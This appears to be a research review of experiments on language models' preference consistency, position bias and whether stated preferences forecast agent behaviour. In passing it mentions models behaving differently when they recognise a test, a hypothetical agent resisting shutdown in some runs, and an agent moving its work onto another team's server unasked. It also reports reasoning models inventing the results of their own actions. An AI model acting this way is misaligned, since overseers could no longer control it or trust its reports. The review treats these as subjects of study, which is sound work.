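Most experiments force a model to pick one of two options, which makes gaps in its preferences hard to see. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a completeness index, but the index measures only how much probability a model gives to the permitted answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability went to other text. A model can score 1 and still choose at random between options it can't compare.

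The usual test for gaps is to improve one option slightly, and an experimenter can also apply it to choice probabilities. The agent above always prefers the readable draft with its typo corrected to the original, but the correction leaves its choices between the readable and thorough drafts split 70–30. An agent with one score per option would have become more likely to pick the readable draft. So a gap can appear as a particular violation of strong stochastic transitivity, in which two of the three options are versions of the same thing.

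This test can't distinguish a gap from a mixture of complete rankings. An agent that has two utility functions and settles each gap by consulting one of them at random would give the same answers as an agent whose complete ranking changes from one occasion to the next. Many of Buchanan and Foster's options differ by only one percentage point of return, so their materials would suit the test, but they don't use the materials this way in their index.

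### Cycles in models' choices

The first well-known result came from Chen and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews reports that the average efficiency index was above 0.997 in each domain, higher than for people in comparable experiments. Andrews accepts that the tests had enough power for their purpose but notes that two goods and a limited number of budgets leave less room for violations than a richer design would.

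Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles that earlier experimenters had used with people. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 in four equal steps. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed gambles like these to lead people into cyclic preferences. A person may go by the prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because their chances of winning are nearly the same, but go by the chances when comparing the first gamble with the last, because the difference is obvious.

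The models made 60,000 choices, answering each time with a single word or symbol. For each combination of model, set of gambles and number format, Song and colleagues tested whether the answers favoured weak stochastic transitivity, or a mixture of rankings, over an unrestricted statistical model. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture and one against the weak condition. All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

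Passing this test doesn't establish that a model has consistent preferences, because a model with no preference between the gambles can also pass. Song and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the gamble listed first would have chosen each gamble exactly half the time, which satisfies both conditions. Some models may have passed this way. That would fit the finding that base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, never failed.

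In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences that language models state between described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They fitted a Thurstone model to these preferences and found that more capable language models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But the language models' answers had no consequences for them.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose between two options and act on the choice. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, mostly from Quora, picked the one it preferred to answer, and answered it. In another, it picked one of two work tasks from different industries and started on it. Each model compared 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of tasks. The researchers counted how many groups of three options formed a cycle.

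More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. The correlation between the logarithm of the cycle rate and a standard index of capability was −0.67. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51, which may explain part of the decline in cycles. If a model strongly prefers A to B and B to C, random noise rarely reverses any of its choices. A model with weaker preferences and the same noise would produce more cycles without being less rational in any other way.

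### The effect of option order

Many of the models favoured options in a particular position, either first or second. On work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1, other things being equal. Wang and colleagues randomised the order but counted cycles from the raw answers. With a random order, a model that always picked the first option would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three options, the same rate as if it had chosen by coin toss.

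They therefore repeated the analysis without the models whose position bias would turn an even choice into a 76–24 split or worse. For questions, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened only from −0.67 to −0.60, with 14 models left. For work tasks, it was −0.25 among the 13 remaining models, too weak to distinguish from no trend. However, five of the seven models removed from the work-task analysis were among the eight least capable in the study. Removing them narrowed the range of capability, which would weaken the correlation even if the trend were real.

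Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because cycles are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent preferences. That is reasonable for a user who wants reliable advice, but the cause matters a great deal to a forecaster, since anyone who knows the order of the options can predict nearly all the choices of a model with Llama 3.3's position bias. Models that reasoned before answering had less position bias on average, perhaps because reasoning let them consider both options.

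Buchanan and Foster measured position bias by offering 12 models two identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. An unbiased model would pick each label half the time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with an average score equivalent to a 58–42 split, while GPT-4o picked the same label more than 99% of the time.

In their other tests, Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and subtracted the effect of position. The portfolios had expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, every model always favoured it. When a model favoured A over B and B over C, it also favoured A over C in at least 95% of cases, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86%. This is a test of weak stochastic transitivity, because it depends only on which option a model favours, not by how much.

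GPT-4o chose almost entirely by position when the portfolios were identical, and its choices between different portfolios were perfectly transitive. Position bias settles a choice when the options are equally good, but a large enough difference in quality outweighs it.

### The strength of a preference

Buchanan and Foster's models were less consistent in how strongly they preferred one portfolio to another. If a model gives each portfolio a fixed score, adding a third portfolio that is worse than both in return and risk should not change the odds between the first two. On an index where 1 means no change, the models' values ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, and seven of the 12 were below 0.6. A value of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. For example, if a model with that value had picked A over B 60% of the time, adding the third portfolio would raise A's share of the choices between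 the two to 82% or lower it to 33%.

Despite this, a simple formula fitted the choices of most models fairly well. It values a portfolio at μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points, and β measures risk aversion. Every model was risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Given a choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%, the formula predicts that Qwen 3 8B, at the low end of the β range, would take the second and Ministral 3 8B, at the high end, would take the first.

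Training could also change these preferences. Llama 3.1 8B, trained toward a β of 0.0045, had a β of 0.00456 on portfolios it had not seen. The training nearly eliminated its bias between identical portfolios but slightly reduced its transitivity score, from 0.994 to 0.958.

Asking for prices is a more demanding test of preference strength. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a user wants and asked them to judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms for that user. In some questions, the models had to state the most the user would pay for an item. In others, they had to state how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another.

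Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $500 for room X, listed at $300, and up to $400 for room Y, listed at $250. X is then worth $200 more than its price and Y is worth $150 more, so Y would have to be $50 cheaper to be as good a deal as X. If the model instead says that Y could cost $20 more and still be as good a deal, it implies that Y is the better choice at the listed prices, which contradicts its earlier answers.

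The Cornell team asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, which removes most of the random variation. They then gave each item the value that best fitted the answers. For every model, no set of values could reproduce all the answers. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels, although the hotel questions had a different design. The answers to the two types of question differed significantly for 42% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model. Clear reversals like the one in the example were rarer, at 2% to 13%.

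These inconsistencies are in a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, so they don't show what the model would choose for itself. People also give inconsistent prices, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether the models are more inconsistent than people. Their test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price. Still, a forecaster needs prices like these to predict how large a bribe or risk an agent would accept, and a stable ranking doesn't provide them.

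### One ranking or several

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues treated each model as having a single ranking that it follows imperfectly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models compared pairs of items in four domains, with 50 items in each: which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, and the models answered each version repeatedly.

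The researchers ordered the items by how often each one won and measured how far each group of three fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. Because some shortfall is inevitable in a finite sample, they also simulated agents with a single ranking and the best-fitting pattern of noise. Almost every model fell short by significantly more than the simulated agents. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

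Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, each with its own scores and its own share of coin-toss answers. On pairs left out of the fitting, the mixtures predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight, and the extra shortfall. The shortfall is the median across eight tests, each with a fixed wording and order:

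| Model | Moral dilemmas: rankings | Moral dilemmas: extra shortfall | City sizes: rankings | City sizes: extra shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 points | 1.00 | 1.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 points | 1.00 | 2.4 points |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 points | 1.11 | 0.02 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 points | 2.18 | 1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 points | 2.99 | 1.7 points |

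The mixtures don't explain every violation. A single ranking is enough to describe Gemma 4's choices in the moral dilemmas, yet those choices still violate the strong condition. A second ranking also doesn't always represent a second set of values. When DeepSeek-R1 compared cities, it placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, so these placements reflect a factual error. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings.

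They repeated the test with a fixed wording and order to show that changes in these hadn't caused the violations. The check works for wording, but fixing the order doesn't remove a position bias. Suppose items A, B and C have scores of 0, 0.9 and 1.8, and the item listed first gets a bonus of 1. If A always comes before B, and B before C, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle even though the scores and the bonus never change. Gemma 4 was among the most position-biased models in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, so position bias may explain part of its shortfall.

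Pooling the two orders removes a constant bias of this kind, and the models still violated the strong condition in the pooled data. But those data mix four wordings, each of which could have produced its own ranking. A test that pooled both orders but used only one wording would rule out both explanations. Without that test, the evidence against a single noisy ranking is strong but not quite conclusive.

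### Why the results don't conflict

These studies disagree less about how models behave than about what to count as inconsistent. Consider how two simple agents would do on each test. The first is the agent that ranks the three drafts A-B-C on 70% of occasions and B-C-A on the rest. The second always picks whichever option comes first:

| Test | Agent with two rankings | Agent that picks the first option |
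|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: both orders pooled, weak condition or mixture | Passes | Passes |
| Wang and colleagues: one answer per pair, random order | Cycle in 21% of trials | Cycle in 25% of trials |
| Buchanan and Foster: favoured option after removing position bias | Passes | No score, because every pair is a tie |
| Chawla and colleagues: strong condition | Fails | Passes |

The agent with two rankings is perfectly transitive by Buchanan and Foster's measure but not by Chawla and colleagues', and both results are correct. Its single answers form cycles because it sometimes picks A over B by one ranking and C over A by the other. A forecaster needs only one ranking to predict which draft the agent will pick more often, but needs both rankings and their weights to predict how often.

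The size of the violations also matters, because a test with hundreds of thousands of answers can detect departures too small to affect most forecasts. The extra shortfalls in Chawla and colleagues' study averaged less than 10 percentage points in every case, so a single ranking could fail the test decisively and still predict the direction of most choices.

### The effect of wording

Changes in wording affected some results but not others. Song and colleagues wrote the same gambles in six ways, and six of the 11 failures they found came from the version that used a dollar sign and gave the chance of winning as a percentage. Ford and colleagues used one wording for each type of question, so their results show the effect of changing the question but not of rephrasing it. Buchanan and Foster replaced the labels A and B with random ones and found no meaningful difference. For budget choices,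 Andrews cites a finding by Wen that giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduces its compliance with GARP.

A prompt can also change what a model prefers without making its choices much less consistent. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between a sure payment and a gamble almost exactly by expected value, so it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $5. When prompted to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth much more on average. It remained fairly consistent, with only a modest fall in compliance with the four conditions. But a forecaster who had measured its attitude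 to risk under a neutral prompt would have predicted many of its choices under the fear prompt wrongly.

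## Whether consistent choices predict what agents do

The consistency tests compare a model's answers with other answers of the same kind, but a forecaster usually wants to know what an agent will do over hours of work, when nobody is offering it a pair of options. Suppose the overnight agent has said in hundreds of paired questions that it would rather see money go to one charity than another. The company might expect it to write a better fundraising letter for the first charity. That is a forecast, because the company measured the preference before seeing any letters. If it had read the letters first and then looked for a preference to explain their quality, it would probably have found one and learned much less.

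### Whether preferences affect effort

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted utilities to each model's choices. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, all for a supposed competition. In one version of each prompt, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked highly if its entry won. In the other version, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt:

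| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to try hard | No such urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models' preferences did not predict how well they wrote. The preferred outcome had no clear effect on writing quality in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the model to try hard had a clear effect in 25 of them. So the models could write better than they usually did, and the judges could detect the difference.

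The models wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. The sponsor was equally fictional in those cases, so disbelief in it may not explain why the models didn't try harder in the others. A model's values can evidently affect its work, but the ranking from paired choices didn't predict when they would.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar split in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. Models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

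Preferences do better at predicting how long a model persists. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told three models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up, and separately asked how much it would like a donation to that recipient. The correlation between liking and persistence was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With fewer than twenty recipients, the two lower correlations could be due to chance. Even the highest correlation means that liking accounts for only about 38% of the variation in average persistence between recipients.

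In another experiment, the same team asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities. GPT-5.5's picks still followed its stated preferences, with a correlation of 0.82 across 100 activities. When it had access to a clock, which it could have used to choose randomly, the correlation fell only to 0.53. The model often read the time first and then decided which option an odd or even number stood for. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at the highest reasoning setting.

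Betley and colleagues collected the ratings in separate conversations, so a forecaster could have used them in advance. Their tests also involved preferences about the recipient and the activity, which were part of the task itself, whereas the writing competition involved a preference about the sponsor's outcome, a remote consequence of doing well. Forecasts about shutdown and resources are mostly about remote consequences, so they are closer to the writing competition, the test that failed.

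### Preferences in games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of measuring the same preferences. They gave three models 15 choice tests about sharing money and protecting the environment, ten of them established tests from earlier research and five of their own design. The models also played three games against a scripted partner whose rule the models knew. The researchers fitted weights for the model's own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment to each set of choices.

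In one game, a player can keep a token or contribute it to a common fund. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the player and 0.8 to the partner. A player that cares only about its own earnings should keep the token, while one that values both players' earnings equally should contribute it, because contributing raises the total from 1 to 1.4.

When the models had no instructions about what to value, they seemed to give their own and their partner's earnings about equal weight in the choice tests, but in the games they gave their partner's earnings almost no weight. Forecasts based on the choice tests therefore underestimated how much each model would take for itself in every game. The error remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it.

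Abels and colleagues fitted a model's weights in one game and used them, without refitting, to predict its actions in a different game. In most comparisons, these predictions were correct more often than predictions that assumed the model would perfectly pursue the values in its instructions.

This is a real forecast, but it has two weaknesses. The models had the same written instructions about what to value in both games, which would make their behaviour more alike across the games. The fitted description also combined preferences with habits, such as a tendency to repeat the previous action, so its success doesn't show how much the preferences contributed.

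### What models do without being asked

The token games also give some evidence about whether models gather resources without being told to. The models took more than their stated preferences implied. But they were playing games about money, and the tokens had no use outside the games, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it came across spare computing power while writing a report.

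Wang and colleagues gave 20 models "free time" with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models made more tool calls, with a correlation of 0.65. But an agent that makes many tool calls isn't necessarily acquiring resources, and a session of at most ten turns gives it little reason to acquire them for later use.

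The team also let models write whatever they liked, then made up questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to ones that real people had asked. The models' free writing was therefore a good guide to their later choices, but only to what models in general prefer, and only when the choice was about more writing of the same kind.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

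An observer can also start from an agent's behaviour and ask how well a goal accounts for it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a policy π by supposing that it pursues a utility function U than by supposing that it acts at random:

MEG(π) = max over q of E[Σ (ln q(a|s) − ln(1/n))].

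The sum runs over the agent's decisions, where a is the action taken in situation s and n is the number of actions available. E averages over what happens when the agent follows π. Each policy q used to predict the agent's actions is as random as possible for the expected utility it achieves. These policies range from perfect pursuit of U, through random choice, to perfect avoidance of U. An agent that pursues U imperfectly can therefore still get a positive score, and one that always minimises U scores as high as one that always maximises it.

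Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

When the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right, a mouse that always moves toward it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, while a mouse that always goes right scores zero. If the cheese is always on the right, both mice score 0.69. Langosco's video game agent would likewise have scored high for pursuing the coin, as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level. The formula compares a goal with random choice, so an observer who wants to rule out habit has to vary the cheese's position.

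The score also describes behaviour after the fact, because the observer picks the best-fitting q after seeing the choices. If U is unknown too, the observer also searches a class of utility functions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use a related method for decisions under uncertainty. They ask a language model for its probabilities and its decision, then find the losses from different errors that would best rationalise what it chose. These losses give a forecast only when applied to decisions that were not used to fit them.

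*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott's definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be right, but a forecaster can do without an objective measure as long as assuming a goal gives better predictions than the alternatives.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

An agent can fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to, or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring a model's abilities first. Their score is

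(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did the task badly.

One study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three, four or five blocks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful model would measure each block several times. In the other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions.

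The researchers tested how well a model could measure by asking it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that well. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17.4 cm and the model's actual towers 16.6 cm, the model's score is 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67.

Most models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it noted that it should probably take more measurements, and it built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed well below its ability.

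In this study, forecasts based on abilities measured beforehand were too high for most models on the larger task. The models' ranking was more stable, since those that used their abilities more fully on one task generally did so on the others. Most of those models were also more willing to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. The team noticed this pattern in the results and had not predicted it, but another team could now test it on new models. The models studied date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions.

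These tests always scored models against the goal in the prompt, so a low score could mean that the model had another goal, such as finishing quickly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes, simple programs that read information from a network's internal activity, to check whether an agent's actions fit its own picture of its surroundings and its plans. This could help distinguish an agent that ignores its goal from one that is lost.

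### Consistent errors and scattered ones

If a model fails at a task, it may fail in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to ask whether future AI systems are more likely to pursue the wrong goal or to blunder. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

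Suppose an agent's code passes a test in a fraction p of runs, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherence is the variance divided by the error, p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p. An agent that never passes therefore has an incoherence of 0, and one that passes 99% of the time has an incoherence of 99%. Over many tests, a high incoherence means that most failures come on tests the agent sometimes passes.

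The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning or more actions, partly because such questions are harder. But among answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were also more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

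Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Allowing models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases. Averaging several answers reduced it more, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of answers. But an agent can't average over several attempts when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a file.

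Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM's post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that under their measure, a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent, though this is no reason to think it lacks goals. The measure also counts a rock as perfectly coherent. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

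Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied to critics that the effect of intelligence is complicated, but that the link between longer tasks and more incoherent errors is extremely robust. The measurements support that link, but they don't show that an agent with scattered errors lacks goals. An agent that should always accept shutdown but resists in 10% of runs has an incoherence of 90%, yet it might resist with great skill in each of those runs. The grid agents that Thornley and colleagues trained varied the length of their runs on purpose and still collected most of the coins.

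The paper's tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded those answers properly. They say that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models become more capable. Forecasts about misaligned goals mainly concern that case. The study's practical lesson for forecasters is narrower. One run of a long task is weak evidence about the next, so it is better to predict how often an agent will do something than what it will do in a particular run.

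### A test that could fail

None of these studies quite tests whether a rationality condition helps to predict what an agent does over a long task. A suitable test would have to compare preferences with habit, on tasks where the two lead to different forecasts. Suppose the company wants to know whether the overnight agent will move its work to a larger server when nobody has told it to. It could proceed as follows:

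1. List the outcomes before collecting any data. The list should say whether a report written on another team's server is a different outcome from one written on the agent's own.
2. Measure the agent's preferences between these outcomes with paired choices, using several wordings and both orders. Check whether the choices meet the condition, and fit utilities to them.
3. Measure the agent's habits by recording how often it moves when the two servers are equally good and both are free to use.
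4. Write down two probabilities for each new task, one based on habit alone and one based on habit and the fitted utilities together.
5. Run the new tasks and see which forecast gave the higher probability to what the agent did.

The second step should let the agent answer that it has no preference, because forcing a choice between two options mixes a model's real preferences with effects of the question format (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026). The company should also check that the agent knows how to move its work. Otherwise, the company may mistake inability for reluctance.

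For the last step, let p₁ be the probability that the forecast from preferences gave to the agent's actual choice, and p₀ the probability from habit alone. The company averages ln(p₁/p₀) over all the choices. This is close to MacDermott's score, with habit in place of random choice and no search for the best fit afterwards. Here are two possible results from 100 tasks of each kind:

| | Spare server | Another team's server | Average score |
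|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from habit | Moves 90% of the time | Moves 90% of the time | |
| Forecast from habit and preferences | Moves 95% of the time | Moves 40% of the time | |
| First possible result | Moves 93 times | Moves 50 times | 0.25 |
| Second possible result | Moves 90 times | Moves 88 times | −0.26 |

In the first case, knowing the agent's preferences clearly helped, although the forecast for the other team's server was ten points too low. In the second, the agent said it minded using another team's server but used it anyway, so the company would have done better to ignore what it said. The company should decide in advance how high the average must be to count as a success. It should also use many different tasks, since 100 runs of one task could all share the same quirk.

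The tasks must look like ordinary work. *Stated Values, Revealed Habits*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that models that recognise a test may give the expected answers but behave differently in use. An agent might leave the other team's server alone only because it suspects a test.

A successful test would still not show that the rationality condition was needed. All of Zhou and Ackerman's models had consistent preferences, so their experiment could not show whether inconsistent models are harder to predict. The company should repeat the test on several models, including some that violate the condition. If its forecasts are just as accurate for the models that violate it, the company has no reason to check the condition before forecasting.
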